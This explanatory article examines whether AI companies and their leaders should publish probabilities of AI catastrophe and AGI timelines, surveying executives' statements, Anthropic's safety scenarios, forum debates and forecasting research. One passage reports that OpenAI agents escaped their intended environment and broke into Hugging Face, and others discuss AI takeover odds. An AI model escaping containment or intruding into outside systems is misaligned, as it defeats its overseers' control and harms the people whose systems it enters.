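# Should AI companies and their leaders publish their own estimates of catastrophe risk and timelines?

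## What AI companies and their leaders have said about risk and timelines

Several heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have said publicly that those systems could kill or disempower much of humanity. A few have given a probability, and some have named the years in which they expect AI to overtake human experts. They gave most of the probabilities in interviews or at conferences, and no major AI company appears to have published an official one. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether companies and their leaders should publish such estimates, and about how precise the estimates should be.

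### The terms

A credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 100%. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. P(doom) is a person's credence that AI will lead to catastrophe, which in this debate means something on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

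A person's p(doom) can vary greatly depending on which outcomes it covers. Suppose a researcher gives 5% to extinction, 10% to a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, and another 10% to an AI-assisted war or pandemic that kills a large share of humanity without ending it. She can truthfully give her p(doom) as 5%, 15% or 25%. The number also depends on whether it covers a fixed period, such as the next ten years, and whether it assumes a condition, such as "if companies keep racing".

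It also matters whether an estimate comes from a leader, the staff or the company. A leader's personal estimate is one person's belief and doesn't commit the company. Finding the spread of views among staff would take a survey; the views of a few outspoken employees aren't enough. An official company estimate would be a probability that the company itself adopts for a defined outcome by a defined date, with somebody answerable for it. Many employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worry about extinction, and its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, posted a figure above 10% in September 2026, but he gave it as his own. The company's 2023 statement "Core Views on AI Safety" describes good and bad scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

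### Dario Amodei's figures

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given numerical estimates since 2023. At the Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference on 10 July of that year, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked him whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but with a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). It isn't clear what "this" covered. Earlier in the session, he had described three kinds of worry: present harms such as bias and misinformation; misuse of more capable models in fields like biology within a couple of years; and, later, autonomous systems that people cannot stop. He put existential risk at the extreme end of the third.

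The wider range, 10 to 25%, dates from autumn 2023. It probably originated in a podcast episode of 6 October, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), which has a segment near the end on the probability of AI catastrophe. CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe* paraphrased the outcome as a catastrophic event with far-reaching consequences for human civilization, which is much graver than "go wrong" but less grave than extinction.

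The best-known figure came on 17 September 2025 at the Axios AI+ DC Summit, when Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei said he really hates the term, but gave a 25% chance "that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Journalists supplied their own descriptions of the bad outcome. Axios' *Amodei on AI* defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* referred to a society-ending disaster, and Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the number to job losses and security risks.

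Windows Central's reading fits Amodei's words best. His two numbers add up to 100%, so the 25% must include every outcome short of a very good one. Things would not have gone really, really well if people survived under an AI-equipped dictatorship, or if half the workforce had no work and no prospect of any. If the whole 25% meant extinction, Amodei would have been claiming that AI will either kill everyone or go very well. He was answering off the cuff, so the arithmetic shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, the probability he assigns to extinction must be some part of the 25%, and he didn't say how large a part.

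His most careful writing on the subject has no such number in it. On 26 January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere around 2027. He then works through five worries about it:

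- the country might have hostile aims of its own;
- terrorists or other rogue actors might use its inhabitants to cause destruction;
- a dictator or a company might use it to seize power;
- it might wreck the labour market just by taking part in the economy;
- the speed of change might destabilize societies in ways nobody has listed.

Amodei is blunt about biology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him on "a serious risk of a major attack", with casualties potentially in the millions or more. But he also wrote that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and mostly endorses in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei gave a probability when a moderator pressed him on stage, but not in his 20,000-word essay. The number would be more useful if he had given it in the essay, where he had room to define it.

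The range came up again in June 2026, in a Bloomberg documentary in the series *The Circuit*. The interviewer, Emily Chang, told Amodei that he had said there was "roughly" a 10 to 25% chance of "civilizational collapse". According to a machine transcript by Cockatoo, he didn't dispute it. He said the probability comes from a "very straightforward recipe": the technology exists, and so do many countries and many companies, with new companies ready to fill any void. He said Anthropic could lower the risk but never bring it to zero, just as an unusually safe airline couldn't promise never to crash. Chang answered that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Amodei agreed that 25% was too high and said the goal was to make it much lower. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* attributes both Chang's answer and his reply to Amodei. According to the summary of the longer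 cut, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he argues that Anthropic lowers the probability more than it raises it.

Amodei's range appears to have hardly moved in almost three years, while the models changed enormously. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, or the estimate may have been too coarse to reflect either. Outsiders can't tell which, because the outcome was described differently each time. His tone did harden. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (September 2026), he called the pace of development a warning sign, said "We need to slow down", and accused the industry of having lied about the risks for too long.

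### Other leaders, and a statement without a number

The statement with the widest support among the companies' leaders gives no probabilities. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of Google DeepMind; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; and hundreds of others. Elon Musk, who announced his AI company xAI that July, had signed a different letter in March, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

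The 2023 sentence acknowledges a risk of extinction but gives no estimate of its size. People who put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50% can sign it in good conscience, which is probably why so many people with such different views did.

As early as 2011, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum whose members had been arguing about superintelligence for years, sent AI researchers a questionnaire that asked for their probability of human extinction from badly built AI. "P(doom)" began as jargon in such communities. During 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to a general audience, podcast hosts and conference moderators began asking guests for theirs, and the question has been standard since. Interviewers can ask it in seconds, and the answer makes a headline. Refusals make headlines too, as with TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). The format also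 explains some of the vagueness in the answers, because moderators seldom specify an outcome or a deadline and guests rarely supply them.

Altman's tone has changed over time. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That year he also quipped that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be some great companies in the meantime. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the line in June 2026. In July 2023 OpenAI warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. By June 2025 Altman was writing about a "gentle singularity". In July 2026 he told an interviewer that AI probably wouldn't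 kill everybody, but he did not rule it out and declined to give odds.

Warnings about AI risk resumed after August 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Within weeks, Altman discussed AI's risk to humanity at length with Shontell (2026) in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) centers on his remark about "two ways AI progress could go very badly". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said safety, rather than business pressure, must set the company's pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its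 developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Neither he nor Altman attached a probability to these warnings.

The estimates most closely connected to OpenAI come from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 lecture, he said that if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, the odds of an AI takeover are something like a coin flip. He separately gave a chance of "maybe 20 percent" that within a year misaligned AI stops people from going about life normally, because they are dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. Wilkins (2026) merged the two estimates in the opening line of *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, writing that the best odds of averting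 a takeover "over the next year or so" are perhaps a coin toss. That is worse than either of Christiano's estimates. Christiano was also speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

At Google, Hassabis has declined to give a figure, saying it would imply a precision nobody has, but he has called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In his answers to the 2011 questionnaire, Legg put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. His range is unhelpfully wide, but he specified an outcome and a time frame, which few of the later answers do. Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. After xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he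 said that the outcome would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

Several of the timelines below refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other speakers use looser definitions.

| Leader | Probability of catastrophe | Outcome in question | Timeline |
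|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–20% (July 2023); 10–25% (autumn 2023); 25% (September 2025) | "Go wrong"; catastrophe for civilization; "really, really badly" | Powerful AI possibly 1–2 years away (January 2026) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Declined to say (July 2026) | AI wiping out humanity | Superintelligence possible within a few thousand days (September 2024) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No figure; "non-zero" (July 2025) | Undefined p(doom) | AGI in five to ten years (March 2025) |
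| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 5% to 50% (2011) | Extinction within about a year of human-level AI | Even odds of human-level AI by 2028 (2011, repeated in 2023) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | Undefined p(doom) | AI smarter than any human within two years (April 2024) |

### The published timelines

Companies have been readier to publish dates than probabilities. On 6 March 2025 Anthropic answered a request from the White House for advice on national AI policy, and in doing so set out what it means by "powerful AI". Such a system would have four properties:

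- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering;
- command of every interface available to a person doing digital work, from text and video to mouse, keyboard and web browser;
- the capacity to reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs it;
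- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic worded its forecast differently in its web summary and its submission. In the summary it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", which is a forecast with a window of a few months. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". That is an earliest plausible date, so almost nothing that happens in 2027 could prove it wrong. Both documents cite Amodei's October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", in which he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. Anthropic also predicted in the submission, without qualification, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

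Amodei kept the hedge in later statements. In the January 2026 essay, he wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" or considerably further out. Axios reported this as a "strong belief" that it would arrive within a year or two. Mowshowitz noticed the "could" and gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. When the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei in 2026 what had surprised him over the previous three years, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, plus or minus a year or two. That margin is rather large for a forecast that names a particular winter, though reasonable for one about a decade.

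As of December 2026, that winter has begun, and the firmer version of the prediction has a few months left. It looks much better than many people would have guessed in March 2025. In September, Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and that OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were speaking openly of AGI's arrival. It is hard to deny that AI has met the Nobel-level standard in mathematics. Meeting it in "most disciplines" is a bigger claim, and the part about laboratories and factories is the hardest to judge from outside, since Anthropic attached no test to any of the four properties. Depending on how strictly they interpret those properties, readers could fairly say that powerful AI is already here or that it is not here yet. Mowshowitz's figure of under 10% now looks too low on either reading.

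OpenAI's dates are easier to check. In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reached the first on schedule. It announced the intern on 6 September 2026, and in the same announcement raised unresolved safety questions about systems that help to build more powerful successors. The second goal is fifteen months off. Because these are goals rather than forecasts, and a company has some power over whether it meets its own goals, meeting them is weaker evidence of foresight than correctly predicting someone else's work would be. Altman wrote that he was making the dates public because, although OpenAI might fail completely, the potential consequences were so large that transparency about the goals was in the public interest.

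## The case for publishing the estimates

AI companies are taking a risk with other people's lives, and supporters of publication argue that those people are entitled to know how large the companies think the risk is. They also argue that companies know things about their systems that outsiders can't find out, that readers interpret words like "catastrophic" differently, and that outsiders can compare a published number with what the company later does. These claims are all plausible, but not all of them support publishing a number. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, and much of it concerned Anthropic, whose published strategy gave people something specific to disagree with.

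### Three scenarios without odds

Anthropic set out that strategy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Making advanced AI safe, the company wrote, might turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible. It divided that range into three scenarios and gave itself a different job in each:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely good enough and a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely. Anthropic would help to deliver the benefits of AI sooner, and might turn to problems such as shifts in power between countries.
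- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people are. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the truth was only nearly that bad, the job might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

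Anthropic warned that the signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that it should "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. The amount of evidence needed depends on how likely the scenario was to begin with, and Anthropic didn't give a figure for that. It did give a rough probability for the speed of progress, calling its picture of rapid advances "more likely than not" to be right.

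In the LessWrong thread *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that he wouldn't want to give an "official organizational probability distribution", but he thought that staff averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", which treats every point in the range as about equally likely until evidence comes in. He said that not much evidence had come in and that individual views varied widely. He added that a 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying", and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against it.

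The 33% comes from dividing the range into three equal parts, and Anthropic never said the parts were equal. If only the hardest tenth of the range counts as pessimistic, the same uniform prior gives 10%.

A full third would also be hard to reconcile with Amodei's 25% chance of things going really badly. If safety is unsolvable in a third of possible worlds, the total can stay at 25% only if people stop building in time in at least a quarter of those worlds. If they stop in only a quarter, the 25% leaves no room for failures in the intermediate scenario, or for dictatorship and bioterrorism. Either Anthropic's leaders were rather hopeful about the world's ability to stop, or they had moved away from the uniform spread. The second seems more likely. In a July 2025 podcast interview, another co-founder, Benjamin Mann, said that the evidence so far pointed away from both extremes and towards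 the middle. He put the chance of an existential or extremely bad outcome between 0 and 10%. Outsiders can piece this together from a forum comment, a podcast and a conference appearance, but they would not need to if the company had published its estimates.

One critic in the thread said the uniform prior could be read charitably as Anthropic taking every viewpoint seriously, or uncharitably as leaving "enough free parameters and wiggle room" to conclude that scaling, the training of ever larger models, was good whatever anybody argued. If someone objects that alignment may be very hard, the company can point to the scenarios where it is easy. Even if alignment is impossible, Anthropic still wants the most advanced models, because it needs them to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

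A plan can rationally recommend the same action in every scenario. But if Anthropic would keep scaling in all three, the spread of probabilities across them doesn't justify the scaling. The company would have to defend the claim that safety research needs frontier models badly enough to be worth the acceleration. Anthropic named a scenario in which AI progress should halt, but it didn't say what it would have to observe to conclude that it was in that scenario. Another participant thought that even "33%ish" was a lot of probability to be accelerating towards.

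### What would make a company stop

Peter Barnett's *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (2023) called on companies to tell the public and policymakers their reasons for building AGI, and to admit that the work could cause human extinction. Barnett thought it a very bad idea to try to build AGI without knowing how to control it, but he granted that certain reasons could make it less unreasonable. A company might want to get there before a less careful rival, fear a world with several competing AGIs, fear China, or need big models to learn how to align bigger ones. He also wanted companies to name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make them strongly consider stopping.

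Which observations should make a company reconsider building AI depends on its reason for building. A company that builds because of China should reconsider if China agrees to a halt that others can verify. If it builds because safety research needs large models, it should reconsider when the same research starts to work on small ones. Naming such an observation ties the company's stated motive to an event, which a probability alone can't do. The weakness is the wording "strongly consider", which would let a company observe the event, consider stopping, and carry on.

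A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had already published its reasons for building AGI, but conceded that it hadn't discussed what would make it stop. LessWrong users later ranked Barnett's post 36th in the site's annual review, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. One reviewer didn't think a responsible developer should pause on its own, but did think it should talk about the "crazy situation" it was in, what it would do in different scenarios, and how large it thought the risks were. The reviewer wrote that no lab had done this and that Core Views did not qualify.

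Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied to Barnett with a more modest request. He wanted each company to have a page on its website with its views on risk. He drafted a sample and warned that the numbers were made up. In it, an imaginary company's leaders put the chance of AI killing more than a billion people at around 10%, and the chance of one of their own systems doing so within five years at around 3%. They also gave around a 3% chance to AI-assisted terrorism on that scale, and around 10% to an AI taking over a large part of the world mostly by itself. The company would link to this page whenever it used the word "catastrophe" elsewhere.

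That draft includes nearly everything missing from the leaders' interview answers: a threshold, a mechanism, and a distinction between the company's own systems and everyone else's. But only one of its figures has a deadline, so a reader can't tell how much of the total risk the company attributes to itself. Greenblatt said he would be satisfied even if a company published quite optimistic numbers, because the disagreement would then be public. He worried, though, that customers might think the first company to publish was crazy.

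The request came up again in 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that graded AI companies on safety, included it in *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of about twenty suggestions. He wrote that a lab should at least describe a plausible worst case and say how likely it thought that outcome was. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied that the company had already done some of this. He cited a rule in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The rule, which forbids customers to use the models in ways that could severely endanger humanity's continued existence, describes a worst case but includes no estimate.

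Hatfield-Dodds was more persuasive about how hard it is to speak in public at all. He routinely ran his comments past several colleagues first to avoid saying anything misleading or confidential, and he found this exhausting. This looks like a good reason for the company to publish one carefully checked page that its staff could point to instead of each having to improvise.

The LessWrong user aysja answered him that Anthropic was making these decisions "on behalf of everyone", and so owed humanity a much clearer picture of how it would make them. A company that believes its own warnings seems to have no good answer to this. People who live near a chemical plant can reasonably ask how likely its owners think an explosion is, and few would accept the reply that the owners had discussed it internally. But people entitled to know what a company believes are not necessarily entitled to a number.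 If Anthropic really has no estimate, it should disclose that, along with how it decided to go ahead without one.

### Words, numbers and conduct

Verbal estimates can hide disagreement about the odds, a problem much older than AI. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on those words. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

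Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Amodei's 2026 essay, objecting that Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" where he could have written that AI might take over or that everyone might die. The milder phrase makes the warning easier to ignore for people who would rather not listen. "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying," Mowshowitz writes. He also notes that Amodei commits himself to little by arguing that powerful AI could get out of control, rather than that it would or probably will. People with very different estimates can agree with that claim, as they can with the one-sentence statement of 2023.

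Mowshowitz asks for bluntness more than for numerical estimates. He credits Amodei for raising the dangers at all, in contrast with Altman's writings. But Amodei's essay doesn't discuss preparing the means to slow AI down if that became necessary. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei can't risk being seen discussing it, so he doesn't treat the omission as much evidence of what Amodei thinks. If he is right, careful readers can learn very little from a chief executive's silence. That would change if companies were generally expected to publish their estimates, because a refusal would then stand out.

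Outsiders already try to check such statements against conduct, though they have only words to work with. Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, who accuses Anthropic of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 the company planned to assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had evidence otherwise. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

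The first passage is about the assumption Anthropic itself should work under, and the second is mainly about when to support stronger rules, so they don't quite contradict each other. Still, Anthropic's position seems to have shifted, and the reason matters. It may now think the pessimistic scenario is less likely, which would be good news, or it may now want more proof before acting on the same fear. Anyone could see which if Anthropic had published a probability in 2023 and another in 2026.

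Another dispute is largely about what people remember hearing, because the alleged assurances were informal. In a post discussed under the heading *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a critic alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. The company later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing that frontier, and the critic says it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

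Olah's rough third, on the other hand, was used to criticize Anthropic. In 2024 the company asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, so that the state could hold companies to account only after a catastrophe. aysja pointed out that Anthropic considered pessimistic scenarios about as likely as the others and planned to respond to them by sounding the alarm. Roughly a third of its safety plan therefore depended on governments being able to act before a catastrophe, the power it was asking California to give up.

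That is a good argument, and nobody could have made it as sharply without the number. It isn't decisive, because someone can believe the risk is 33% and still hold Anthropic's position that the field was too new for prescriptive rules and that the state might enforce the wrong ones. But the disagreement is now about whether the state could regulate well, which is a narrower and more useful question than whether Anthropic means what it says about the danger.

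### If we build, if we stop

A total probability of catastrophe isn't enough to judge a company's decision to keep building. Suppose that a company publishes a total risk of 10%. That figure and all the others in this example are invented. The 10% is what the company expects if it carries on as planned, and it is compatible with two very different situations:

| Chance of catastrophe (invented figures) | If the company's work makes things safer | If the company's work makes things more dangerous |
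|---|---|---|
| The company keeps building | 10% | 10% |
| The company stops and its rivals continue | 12% | 8% |
| All the leading developers stop together | 3% | 3% |

In the middle column the company lowers the risk by two percentage points, perhaps because its safety research spreads to its rivals. In the right-hand column it raises the risk by two points, perhaps because it makes everybody hurry. The published total is the same in both columns. The relevant figure for the decision is the difference between the chance of catastrophe if the company builds and the chance if it stops, and only conditional estimates show it. If the catastrophe is extinction, each percentage point of difference means about 80 million expected deaths.

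As the bottom row shows, a joint stop would cut the risk from 10% to 3% even where the company's own work makes things safer. A company that believed these numbers would have good reason to keep building and also to tell every government that it would welcome being made to stop along with its rivals. In Barnett's model statement, the company similarly says that it wishes it didn't have to do this.

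Amodei argues that Anthropic lowers the probability of catastrophe more than it raises it, but he hasn't said by how much. Other founders have made similar arguments. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI. These companies can't all be more careful than the others, and seeing their conditional estimates side by side would make that hard to overlook.

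Nobody will ever observe what would have happened if a company had stopped, so the company could pick whichever gap makes it look best. But it would have to give reasons that other people can examine, such as how soon a rival would catch up, where its researchers would go, and whether any competitor has adopted its safety methods. Outsiders know more about each of these than about the chance of extinction.

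### What insiders know

A company's private knowledge is mostly about its models and plans, including what its unreleased systems can do, how they misbehaved in testing, and how much computing power the next one will get. This gives insiders an advantage in forecasting the next year or two. It is less clear that they know much more than anyone else about whether superintelligence would kill people. Olah said in 2023 that there was no real empirical evidence on how hard alignment would be. Private knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to publish timelines than p(doom), at least until superintelligent systems exist.

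aysja described what the gap is like from the other side. Several times, after criticizing Anthropic, aysja had heard that things wouldn't look so bad to someone who knew what was going on behind the scenes. The people who said so couldn't reveal what it was. They may well have been right, but a company can't expect strangers to take its safety on trust when the evidence is secret and the danger is to everyone.

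Daniel Kokotajlo has done more than most to turn this idea into policy. He resigned from his governance job at OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticizing OpenAI, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

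In October 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is much warier of regulation, published a joint proposal in *Time*. They wanted frontier companies to do four things:

- tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a system, even if they haven't released it;
- publish the goals and rules that they train their models to follow;
- publish their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, for outsiders to criticize;
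- protect employees who report dangers.

In 2025 Kokotajlo added that building AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He argued that only a few people inside the company could notice if its alignment plan was failing, and that those same people would hold an alarming amount of power.

Most of these proposals would give outsiders evidence for making their own estimates, which may be more useful than the company's. But the same reasoning applies to internal forecasts. If a company expects its systems to automate most of its own research by a certain month, and is hiring and buying chips accordingly, that expectation is one of the most informative facts it has. The AI Futures Project publishes its own dates and has revised them in public, so it is at least possible for an organization to publish a wrong timeline and keep operating.

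Kokotajlo also signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter of 4 June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that AI companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how adequate their safeguards were and how high various risks were, but only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who made confidential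 information about risks public after those channels had failed.

The letter is relevant to how far anyone should trust a company's probability estimate, though its signatories didn't ask any company for one. An official figure of 2% would be much more trustworthy if an employee who thought the risk was 40% could say so without losing their job or their shares.

OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements in May, after journalists exposed the agreements. It responded to the letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial and pointing to its anonymous hotline. In July, whistleblowers asked the US securities regulator to investigate the company's agreements with its staff. In 2025, California passed a law that protects some AI employees, chiefly those whose job is to deal with the gravest risks, when they report a danger to the authorities or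 within their company. The law doesn't protect them if they go to the press.

Informal pressure is harder to prevent by law. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, Nanda, still at DeepMind, doubted that anybody would fire a safety researcher for one blunt remark. He worried more that bad publicity would make senior managers see safety researchers as troublemakers. He advised assuming that anyone who represents a large company in front of a large audience is not fully speaking their mind.

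## The case against publishing them

Some opponents of publication think an AI catastrophe is too far-fetched to be worth estimating. Others fear a catastrophe and worry that a company's forecast could push its rivals to move faster. Because these objections rest on such different assumptions, a reply to one may not answer another.

### The numbers may be worthless

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody should accept a probability without a justification for it. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for their evidence. They know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is sound, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

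One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer can price a driver's risk because it has records of many similar drivers. People have tried to do this for AI using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. But none of these helps much in judging whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or keep control of it.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a model of the process. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate how often large ones occur, and can estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory lets anyone calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system from its design.

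That leaves personal judgement. A forecaster who can't explain a hunch may still earn trust through a good record, as some election forecasters have. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something as different as human extinction. They add that ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate rare risks. They show this with two imaginary forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance.

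Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the lowest forecast she allows herself is ε = 0.01. The two forecasters then agree on 99% of questions, and their average scores barely differ. The gap between their averages is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and to ε³ under the Brier rule, which scores the squared error. The number of forecasts needed to distinguish the gap from luck grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is on the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier rule.

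Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. So testers could identify someone who exaggerates rare risks, but it would take a long time. Such a test still wouldn't validate anyone's p(doom), because a person who has proved good at forecasting rare floods and bankruptcies may have no insight into superintelligence.

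Two of the best-known AI researchers disagree about the danger but share this low opinion of the figures. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any estimate a wild guess, and Hinton told CNN that people who offer one are "just giving you their gut feeling", Axios reports. Both have guessed anyway. Hinton says 10 to 20%, and LeCun gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

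### What surveys and tournaments have found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an October 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others, chosen at random, gave the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause that outcome.

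The medians also hide wide disagreement. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the broader question ranged from 0% to 70%. The median also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40 and 60% when the audience of a public event at Harvard answered a nearly identical question. A company that polled only its most worried staff would have the same selection problem.

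More time and better incentives don't seem to make people agree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. They worked in teams from June to October, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Rose Hadshar reports that the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite months of argument.

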